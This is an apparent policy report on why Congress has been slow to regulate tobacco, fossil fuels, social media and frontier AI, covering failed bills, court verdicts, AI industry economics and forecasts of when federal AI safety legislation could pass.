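Congress has made one major change to the immunity, withdrawing it in 2018 from sites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. The bill passed 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate, with Facebook's support. The classified-ad site Craigslist closed its personal ads rather than risk lawsuits. Three years later, government auditors found that federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. Opponents of further changes often cite this result.

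### Where the federal bills died

| Bill | How far it got | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy bills after Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Introduced after hearings | Congressional leaders held no floor votes |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | House committee approved it 53–2 | Speaker Nancy Pelosi held no vote, and the Senate committee's chair opposed it |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act, 2021–22 | Judiciary committees in both chambers approved it | Party leaders held no floor votes |
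| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), 2024 | Senate passed it 91–3 | House leaders held no floor vote |
| KOSA and the House's KIDS Act, 2026 | House passed its version; a Senate committee approved a stronger one | The chambers disagreed |

None of these bills lost a floor vote. Leaders often avoid votes on bills they expect to fail, so the lack of a vote doesn't prove that companies influenced them. But it spares members from voting publicly against something popular.

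In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. A personality quiz had collected the data, mostly on friends of the people who took it. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress for two days in April, and senators introduced several privacy bills, but the hearings produced no law. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue, for breaking an earlier privacy settlement.

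California passed its own privacy law in June 2018, which made a national one harder to negotiate. The 2022 bill would have limited the data companies could collect and let people sue over violations, in exchange for overriding most state privacy laws. Both votes against it in committee came from California Democrats, and Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said it didn't guarantee Californians the protections they already had. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. She agreed on a new version with a House Republican in 2024, but this time Republican leaders objected and the House committee canceled its vote. The main opponents in 2022 thus wanted stronger protection, and preempting state laws was the main obstacle, as it later was for AI.

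The antitrust bills followed a 16-month House investigation, which found in 2020 that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had monopoly power. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred the largest platforms from unfairly favoring their own products, for example by ranking them above competitors' products in search results. The four companies spent about $55 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2021. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, counted at least $36 million in television and internet ads against the antitrust bills by mid-2022. Apple's and Google's chief executives also personally lobbied senators.

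Some Democrats feared that the bill's wording would let officials punish platforms for removing hate speech. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, said the bill lacked the 60 votes it needed, while its sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, believed it had them. Schumer never brought it to a vote. That December Congress passed two much smaller antitrust measures, which raised the fees for reviewing large mergers and helped state attorneys general keep their cases in the courts they chose.

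### The Kids Online Safety Act

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced KOSA a few months later. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in their design to reduce listed harms to minors, including certain mental health disorders, drug addiction and sexual abuse, according to CT Mirror (2026).

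Blackburn, in *The verdicts are in*, blames KOSA's failure in the House on lobbying by Meta and other companies. Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) also says Meta helped derail the bill. But Microsoft and Snap endorsed it in 2024, and Elon Musk's X helped revise it that December. Speaker Mike Johnson still wouldn't hold a vote, and said he was worried about free speech.

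House Republicans then tried to write a version their own members would accept. The Washington Times (2026) reported that by March 2026 they had made at least three attempts in two years, and that Democrats had opposed each one. In June the two parties' leaders on the House Energy and Commerce Committee compromised on the KIDS Act, which combined a weaker KOSA with other bills. It would require "reasonable policies" against certain harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and new parental controls, including for AI chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) notes that the compromise also let states keep stricter laws. The House passed the bill on June 29 by 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required by the fast-track procedure its leaders had used.

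House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had blocked KOSA in 2024, called the KIDS Act "landmark legislation" in *House Passes KIDS Act to Protect Children, Teens Online* (2026). But it had no duty of care, and Blumenthal and Blackburn declared it "dead on arrival." On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved their version by voice vote. It had 75 cosponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, so a filibuster was probably not the main obstacle. The full Senate has apparently not voted on it since, and both bills will expire in January unless Congress acts in its last weeks.

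Meta changed its position during these negotiations. It lobbied for a clause giving platforms immunity from child-harm claims, which could have undermined thousands of lawsuits, according to *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (Godoy, 2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Godoy cites an unnamed source who said Meta had offered to stop opposing KOSA in return. The proposed language would also have overridden state laws on children's online safety and privacy. Meta would have accepted a federal duty of care in exchange for protection from juries and state legislatures, which by then threatened it more than Congress did.

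Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that opposes KOSA as censorship, says in *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* (2026) that Meta's real aim was preemption of state AI laws. The White House was seeking support for preemption at the time, as Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports, but the group's claim about Meta's motive is an inference.

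### Two laws that passed

In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business or see it banned. TikTok had lobbied hard against the bill and prompted its users to call their representatives. Calls flooded congressional offices the day a House committee took up the bill, which it approved 50 to 0. When the Senate hesitated, House leaders attached the measure to a $95 billion foreign aid package, which passed the Senate 79 to 18.

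Supporters of the TikTok divestiture law had advantages that KOSA's supporters lacked. They could present the law as protection against a foreign government, and it imposed no duties on American platforms, some of which would gain if a competitor disappeared. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, largely because of the risk that China could obtain Americans' data. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement until investors led by American companies took over TikTok's US business in January 2026.

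The Take It Down Act of 2025, which passed the House 409 to 2, gives platforms 48 hours to remove a sexual image after the person shown in it reports that it was published without consent. Few people defend publishing such images, and people who had been victims as teenagers campaigned for the law. Meta, Google and TikTok supported it, and complying takes them little extra work because they already had systems for removing posts. Some civil liberties groups warned that people would use false reports to suppress legal material, but too few members of Congress shared that concern to block the bill. The law doesn't require platforms to change how they recommend posts or keep users online, which is what KOSA's sponsors most want to regulate.

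### States, Europe and Australia

States have passed many laws on social media, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged many of them in court. In 2025, federal judges struck down Arkansas and Ohio laws that required parental consent for minors' accounts. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to show are generally protected speech, which makes laws about content especially vulnerable to legal challenge.

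The states have won some cases too. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check users' ages. It also let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent on social media while a lawsuit continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional. An appeals court let California enforce most of its law limiting "addictive" feeds for minors. Laws that regulate design instead of content seem more likely to be upheld, but legislators may wait years to find out.

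The European Union has regulated the same companies more broadly. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Its Digital Markets Act restricts self-preferencing much as the American antitrust bill would have done. Both became law in 2022, but the EU did not issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, until December 2025.

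Australia acted fastest. Its Parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. Since December 2025, platforms have faced fines of up to A$49.5 million (about US$33 million) if they don't take reasonable steps to keep younger children off. Platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, though that figure doesn't show how many children opened new ones.

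### The 2026 verdicts

Families and states found a way around Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design instead of users' posts. In the first such case to reach a jury, a young woman in Los Angeles said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child through features such as endless scrolling and harmed her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent.

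The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The state's attorney general had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and state investigators had posed as children online to gather evidence. This case rested on a consumer protection law, so the state didn't have to prove that an app had caused a particular person's depression.

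A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the first verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta also said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict. Higher courts could still decide that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects features such as recommendation feeds.

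Meta earned about $201 billion in revenue in 2025, or $6 million roughly every 16 minutes. But Blackburn counts more than 2,000 similar lawsuits. If each ended with the same $6 million award, the total would be about $12 billion, although many plaintiffs would probably lose or settle for less.

On August 26 Meta agreed to settle with US states that accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. It promised to change its products, and an official told reporters the deal would lead to "basically the same place" as KOSA. The official also said legislation would have been better because it would have bound Meta's competitors. That was reasonable, though Meta had spent years opposing the legislation. As with tobacco in 1998, the states used a settlement to get some of what Congress hadn't enacted.

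The lawsuits also made the details of any federal law more important. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that the KIDS Act would shield companies in court by establishing that they have no duty to design safe products. A weak federal law could therefore leave families worse off than no law.

### Industry power and other obstacles

Free-speech law is a serious obstacle to KOSA. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression objects even to the weaker House bill because it would let officials redesign the places where people speak. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another civil liberties group, thinks most platforms won't be able to trust the ages users give and will rely on identity documents and systems that estimate age from users' activity or face scans. Neither objection depends on Meta's lobbying. Blumenthal answers that the Senate bill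 concerns design and is "content neutral," but a duty to prevent eating disorders could lead a cautious company to remove posts about dieting.

Scientists also disagree about how much harm social media does. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Surveys like these can't separate cause from effect. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) came closer by using the dates on which Facebook reached different American colleges. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as it typically does after a job loss. But these findings from college students using Facebook in 2004 to 2006 may not apply to 12-year-olds on Instagram, and a jury's verdict about one woman can't settle the question either.

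These obstacles explain less about the other bills. Lawmakers can justify a privacy law without proving that an app causes depression, and privacy rules raise fewer free-speech problems than a duty of care. The 2022 privacy bill failed mainly because its supporters couldn't agree whether it should override state laws. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) describes a similar problem with child safety, where both parties want to act but can't agree on a workable compromise.

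The antitrust bill is better evidence of industry power. It had Republican and Democratic sponsors and committee approval in both chambers, but its opponents were well funded, and Schumer never brought it to a floor vote. He may have been right that it lacked 60 votes, though, and some senators had their own doubts about the text.

Australia and the EU show that legislators can regulate rich platforms against the companies' wishes. Neither has a First Amendment, and in Australia a government with the opposition's support can pass a bill in days. The companies are also foreign there, so politicians risk fewer jobs and donations by regulating them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of American institutions from the effect of the companies' influence at home.

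Support for KOSA may also be weaker than its 91 Senate votes suggest. A senator who doubted the bill could please the parents who had campaigned for it by voting yes, and leave House leaders to stop it.

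## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Congress passed its first law on smoking and health 15 years after researchers had good evidence that cigarettes caused lung cancer. It has passed no law on frontier AI safety in the three years since leading researchers and executives publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Federal regulation of AI isn't slow by comparison, because none of the three older industries faced a new federal rule within three years of the warning either. The table gives the years since each warning in parentheses.

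| | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | Social media | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | 1950 | 1988 | 2018 | 2023 |
| First binding federal rule | 1965, warning label (15) | 2010, car emissions (22) | 2025, removal of sexual images (7) | No statute (3 so far) |
| Comprehensive federal rule | 2009 (59) | None (38 so far) | None (8 so far) | None (3 so far) |
| Closest failed bill | 1998 bill, 3 votes short of ending Senate debate | Waxman-Markey, passed the House 219–212 | Kids Online Safety Act, passed the Senate 91–3 | FRONTIER Act, stalled in committee |
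| Use of preemption | Federal law overrode state advertising rules, and state laws overrode local ones | Congress canceled permission for California's stricter car rules in 2025 | A dispute over state laws sank the 2022 privacy bill | Senate rejected a moratorium 99–1, and later bills offered duties in exchange |
| What finally moved policy | Surgeon General's report, state lawsuits, a split industry and a new president | A Supreme Court ruling, later cheap solar power and one-party control | Victims' campaigns and jury verdicts | Hacks by AI agents, though only in the states so far |

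### How the dates were chosen

Each warning date is the year strong evidence or expert opinion reached a wide public. For tobacco that was 1950, when studies in two countries agreed. If the count starts instead in 1964, when the Surgeon General endorsed the science, the first rule took one year and the comprehensive one took 45. Congress therefore passed a weak law soon after the government accepted the evidence but took decades longer to pass a strong one.

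For climate change, the lag starts in 1988, when James Hansen testified to the Senate. A National Academy of Sciences panel had already estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, and starting from that estimate would make the lag nine years longer. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, and in 2010 the EPA issued its first limits for cars, which it has since repealed. The lag would be 34 years if the Inflation Reduction Act counted as comprehensive, but that law subsidized clean energy without limiting carbon dioxide.

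The lag between warning and law is hardest to measure for social media. It is seven years if counted from the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 to the Take It Down Act of 2025, but the scandal concerned personal data and the act concerned sexual images. Counting from Frances Haugen's 2021 disclosures about teenagers shortens the lag to four years. By a stricter standard, Congress still hasn't answered either warning.

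For AI, the date is May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Five months later, President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests. If his order counts, AI is the fastest of the four cases, but the order lasted only 15 months. California enacted SB 53 28 months after the statement. If we count from the hacks of July 2026 instead, Congress has had less than half a year to act.

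### Patterns in the older cases

Industries have often accepted a weak law to avoid a stronger one. SB 53 looks like an example, since several developers that had fought SB 1047 welcomed it. But it didn't stop Illinois from requiring audits or California's officials from recommending shutdown powers 14 months later. The 1965 tobacco law blocked stronger warnings because it had a preemption clause. Without one, legislators can add to a weak law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act imposes stronger duties than SB 53 but carries more risk of blocking further regulation, because its override of state laws never expires.

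Culpepper's claim that business does best when few voters are watching fits most of the record. Tobacco companies did well with state legislators but lost by more than two to one when they appealed to California's voters. AI companies got some of their best results in the last weeks of drafting SB 53, while the industry lost nearly every public vote on data centers. Waxman-Markey is an exception, because its opponents won a very public fight with many of the loudest voters on their side. Public attention helps regulation only if the voters who are paying attention want it. Even then, legislators have to agree on a text, and they have not yet done so for children's online safety.

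Lawsuits and disasters moved policy in all three older industries, sometimes in unexpected directions. The Deepwater Horizon spill helped pass rules on oil spills but hurt the climate bill. For AI, accidents have so far mattered more than lawsuits. Anthropic's Mythos model led Trahan to join negotiations before the model had hurt anyone, and California planned stricter rules after the summer's hacks. But Congress passed nothing, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord. Courts may also be less useful than they were against tobacco, because a near miss inside a lab usually injures nobody, which leaves no plaintiff to demand the company's internal documents.

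Governments have also loosened rules after adopting them. Congress cut the 2022 clean energy subsidies within three years. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, and New York diluted the RAISE Act before its start date. But the EU's frontier duties have survived, and smoking bans became stricter over time. Few voters would notice if a state dropped an audit requirement, the way they would notice and miss smoke-free restaurants.

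### How AI differs

AI companies and their backers disagree about regulation in public and fund rival super PACs, whereas the big tobacco companies mostly stayed united for half a century. Philip Morris then came to support FDA regulation, and Congress passed a law within about a decade. That law also protected Philip Morris from newer competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic could similarly gain from rules that a start-up would struggle to afford to follow. But a bill can still fail when the industry is divided. The companies that expected to gain from Waxman-Markey outspent those that expected to lose, and it did not become law.

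Tobacco companies denied for decades that cigarettes were dangerous, whereas AI executives say their product might be dangerous, so they can't easily prolong doubt about whether a risk exists. They can still argue about who should test models, whether a given test measures the danger, and whether regulation would benefit China. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and two years later he opposed requiring government approval for powerful models.

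Public distrust of AI also came early. In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. By contrast, more than four in ten American adults smoked when the 1950 studies came out, and Facebook had grown for 14 years before Cambridge Analytica. Smokers and Facebook users already had a habit to defend. AI users may develop one too, so supporters of regulation can't count on keeping this advantage.

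Cigarettes changed little between 1965 and 2009, so a late rule still fitted the product, but AI can change a great deal before a bill passes. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), cites a measure of the longest software tasks that AI models complete half the time, based on how long a human expert takes to do them. That length has been doubling every several months. If it doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold during one two-year Congress. A statute that lists specific tests could be obsolete before officials enforce it, which is a good reason to let an agency update the tests.

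Finally, the worst harms feared from AI haven't happened, whereas smokers were already dying of lung cancer in 1950. Opponents of regulation can reasonably say that the danger is unproven, and supporters have few victims to bring to a hearing. A late tobacco law still protected everyone who hadn't started smoking, but if the main danger from AI is a single catastrophe, a law passed afterward will be too late for its victims.

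### How much depends on the AI industry

An industry's structural power can increase as the industry grows, even if its lobbyists achieve nothing. In the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, and business investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026). Estimates of AI's share of recent growth range from most of it to almost none. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 65 percent of growth over three quarters to AI investment. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) gives a lower estimate.

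Imports explain much of the disagreement. If an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), so GDP stays the same. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that AI-related investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI-related imports subtracted. Apollo's figure seems to count only the investment. Soto and colleagues add that the national accounts have no separate line for AI, so each analyst must decide how much software and computer spending to include.

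In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but imports accounted for about 1 point of that. Furman concludes that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including extra spending by people whose shares had gained value. If the boom and the share gains both ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. These estimates come from one model and leave out any gains in productivity. They suggest that the economy could absorb a slowdown in AI, but officials may act on the more dramatic estimates.

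Furman puts the investment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts expected five technology companies to invest $892 billion in 2026, nearly twice the $465 billion they had forecast a year earlier. Not all of that is for AI. Other industries are losing out. Rainey says data centers have crowded out home building, and Furman finds that spending on factory construction fell 22 percent in a year. Builders and manufacturers could become allies of people who want to slow the boom.

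Slok and colleagues estimate that AI investment will average 1.9 percent of GDP from 2022 to 2029, compared with 2.3 percent for railroads from 1865 to 1890. Columbia Business School cites its professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of 2.8 percent, which would exceed the railroad boom at its peak. Yet Congress regulated the railroads in 1887, during that boom. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that states couldn't regulate interstate rail rates, and Congress filled the gap. This somewhat supports the view that overriding state laws can push Congress to act, though the railroads' new regulator was weak for almost two decades.

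AI companies make up much of the stock market. At the end of October, eight companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, accounted for more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026). *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) puts the share at 49 percent by counting 41 companies, including eight utilities. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the Council's eight companies, and much of the value belongs to companies that sell chips, phones and cars.

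Share prices rose the day after the midterms, as investors were relieved that the results were clear. But the next day, November 5, the S&P 500 fell 4.36 percent as investors considered what Democratic victories and local ballot measures meant for data centers. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) put the loss at roughly $3 trillion. *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the selloff in AI stocks had reached $6 trillion by November 16 and that pension funds were checking their exposure. This resembles the automatic punishment Lindblom described, since no company organized the fall in share prices. But weak technology earnings also contributed, and shares recovered slightly the next morning.

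Democrats don't seem to have backed away from regulating AI. Five days after the fall, EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) listed technology oversight among the party's priorities. Democrats were still planning AI legislation on December 4, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

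Investors also seemed to worry more about construction than safety rules. The day before the big fall, shares in the electricity company Vistra fell 14 percent while some of the largest technology companies gained. If audits cost each of the five companies in Slok's forecast $50 million a year, the total would be 0.03 percent of their planned investment. Structural power therefore protects AI companies much better against a ban on data centers or a pause in training than against an audit requirement.

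The armed forces increasingly depend on AI too. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). About 80,000 had used generative AI when Trump's second term began. The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher count and quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer, who responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

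The Pentagon depends on frontier AI more than on any one developer. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the department declared the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic to other companies. A developer that threatened to withdraw its models over an audit law would probably lose its Pentagon contract to a rival. But the Pentagon might oppose a rule that slowed every American developer at once.

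### Three laws that came quickly

In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, to severe birth defects. Eleven months later, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked, and no member of either chamber voted against the bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had a bill ready because he had been investigating the industry since 1959. The FDA already existed to enforce the new law, and had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old one. The disaster revived Kefauver's failing bill and the industry gave way on testing, but his measures to lower drug prices, which had been dropped earlier, were not restored.

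The ozone treaty took longer. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the warning but only two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986. The treaty at first required only a 50 percent cut, but governments agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out. Most of the harm was still ahead when governments acted, as it is with AI.

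The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act eight months later. Congress might have passed a weaker law if the phone company WorldCom hadn't disclosed a $3.8 billion accounting fraud in June 2002, which kept attention on the Enron scandal months before an election. The act set up a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audited, because this created a conflict of interest. Auditors of AI developers could have the same conflict. Congress loosened the act in 2010 by exempting smaller companies from one of the most expensive audits it required.

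AI regulation meets some of the conditions that made these laws possible. Congress has bills it could revive after another accident, and the industry has only a few large developers. But CAISI, with a budget of $15 million a year, is not comparable to the FDA. DuPont could sell a different refrigerant, while a lab that had to stop developing stronger models would have no obvious substitute to sell. That makes a pause harder to pass than audits, which let developers keep selling the same product. All three earlier measures also had a president willing to sign them.

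### The problem with choosing slow cases

Tobacco, fossil fuels and social media are famous partly because regulation took so long. Suppose 100 industries received serious warnings and legislators regulated 90 of them within ten years. Someone who studied only the three longest fights would conclude that regulation takes decades, even though it rarely did. The median lag to a first binding federal rule is 15 years for the three slow cases. Adding the drug law, the CFC spray ban and Sarbanes-Oxley cuts the median to five and a half years, but that estimate is no better, since this report includes those three cases because they were fast.

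To draw a fair sample, a researcher would list the warnings before looking up their outcomes. Baumgartner and colleagues' random sample of 98 issues comes closest to this, and policy changed on 40 of them within four years. Most of the issues did not involve dangerous products, however, and some of the changes favored business. The figure is evidence against the idea that organized interests nearly always prevent change, but it doesn't show how long frontier AI regulation should take.

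The six cases are also biased toward warnings that turned out to be right, because people remember those. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead, then dropped the label in 2000 after scientists concluded that the finding didn't apply to people. Food companies and dieters had fought the ban, and the delay they won did little harm. Legislators in 1977 couldn't easily have known whether the warning about saccharin would prove right, as the warnings about tobacco did, and legislators now have the same difficulty with AI.

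## Estimating how long the window stays open

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments in October 2024 to act on AI policy "in the next eighteen months", or by about the end of April 2026, and warned that the window for preventing risks was closing fast. Unlike most claims that time is running out, this one has a date, so it can turn out to be wrong.

Governments partly met the deadline. By April 2026 the EU's frontier AI duties were in effect and California and New York had enacted their laws, but Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. Anthropic had called a federal law the ideal outcome and state laws a backstop, so it got roughly its second choice. It had also offered its own safety policy as a prototype for the law, and a law modeled on that policy would have placed little extra burden on it.

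The company meant the time left before models became dangerous, which is different from how long legislators would stay willing to pass a law. Its forecast of the danger held up well, though a company has an advantage when it forecasts its own products. In 2023 it warned that models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and weapons within two to three years, and it announced Mythos in April 2026. As a political forecast, the deadline would have been wrong, because the strongest federal bills came after it. After the Mythos announcement, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that evidence of risk and a public backlash had opened a "unique window of opportunity."

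### Other claims about the time left

Most later claims concern a single session of Congress. On September 10, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window before the midterms "essentially shut" and quoted Senator John Kennedy as saying that passing an AI bill by then "would be impossible." By September 29 the negotiations had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

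They were right about the midterms, but the window later reopened. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws.

Pessimists have the better record over short periods. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study in which 24 American experts took part in early 2025, concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* predicted that the 2025 negotiations over preemption would fail, and they did. By contrast, an August piece in Fortune (2026) claimed that Washington was getting closer to a federal framework "every day." But most bills never pass, so anyone who predicts that Congress won't pass a particular law next year will usually be right. The pessimists'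 record is therefore weak evidence about whether a law will still be possible in 2030.

Some writers think the greater danger is acting too early. Rikki Schlott told the Cato Institute she was suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate about an issue." Her article *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (2026) appeared five weeks before the midterms. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called that bill's measures some of the most radical in American legislative history. In this view, an open window is a risk because bad laws can pass as easily as good ones. Anthropic made a related point in 2024 when it warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation," but it concluded that legislators should act before a crisis, whereas the sceptics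 want them to wait until the excitement has passed.

Predictions can also affect the outcome. In a piece on whether Congress would pass major AI legislation before 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that a widespread expectation of inaction can become self-fulfilling. A senator who thinks a bill will fail won't spend months on it. So whatever they actually believe, people who want a law have a reason to say the window is open but closing, and companies that oppose one have a reason to say it is shut.

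### What forecasters expected

Forecasting sites at least require people to give a number. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* closed with a 1 percent chance that a binding federal AI law would pass before 2026, and none passed. Metaculus, which scores its forecasters on accuracy, has asked about longer periods. The table's Metaculus figures come from an October 2025 list of its questions and from three individual questions, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory* and *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

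The other figures are market prices. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* show prices from the betting site Kalshi. Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026) reports one from its rival Polymarket. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* was a play-money market on an override of state laws.

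| Event | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law, regulation or executive order requires safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029 (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 35% |
| | October 2025 | 25% |
| | June 2026 | 35% |
| Evaluations for catastrophic risk by accredited bodies become mandatory before 2035 (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 45% |
| New federal AI safety requirement, by statute or executive order, in 2026 (Metaculus) | July 2026 | 21% |
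| Law restricting products that use large language models by the end of 2026 (Kalshi) | March 2026 | 32% |
| | June 2026 | 17% |
| Federal AI safety bill becomes law by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | May 2026 | 13% |
| Federal override of state AI laws by January 3, 2027 (Manifold) | November 2025 | 38% |
| | March 2026 | 24% |

All of these numbers predate the November elections. By June, bettors had traded only about $7,100 on the Kalshi question, including $31 in the previous day, so one person could have moved the price. Kalshi would count a law that kept Americans from using foreign chatbots, but might not count one that required audits of frontier models. Two of the Metaculus questions count executive orders, which the next president can revoke.

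The best test of the thesis would be forecasts for one rule at several dates. The 35 percent forecast for 2029 and the 45 percent forecast for 2035 are for different questions, and the 2035 one is stricter because it requires accredited evaluators. If both were for the same rule, they would imply about a 15 percent chance of passage each year until January 2029 and, if it hadn't passed by then, less than 3 percent a year over the following six years. That drop would look very much like a closing window, but the stricter 2035 requirement alone could explain it.

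### A model of closing and reopening

Two numbers are enough for a simple model. In each year that the window is open, a law passes with probability p, or the window shuts for good with probability h, the closing rate. Otherwise the window stays open and legislators get another year. If p is 25 percent and h is 15 percent, the window stays open without a law 60 percent of the time. The chance that a law ever passes is

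0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.6² × 0.25 + … = p / (p + h) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5%.

This result depends only on the ratio of p to h. Doubling p to 50 percent raises the chance of a law to 77 percent, and so does halving h to 7.5 percent. Campaigners could therefore help as much by blocking a permanent federal override of state laws as by building support for a new bill.

In the model, h and p are constant. People who think time is running out expect h to rise and p to fall as the industry grows. Others expect the reverse as more voters come to care.

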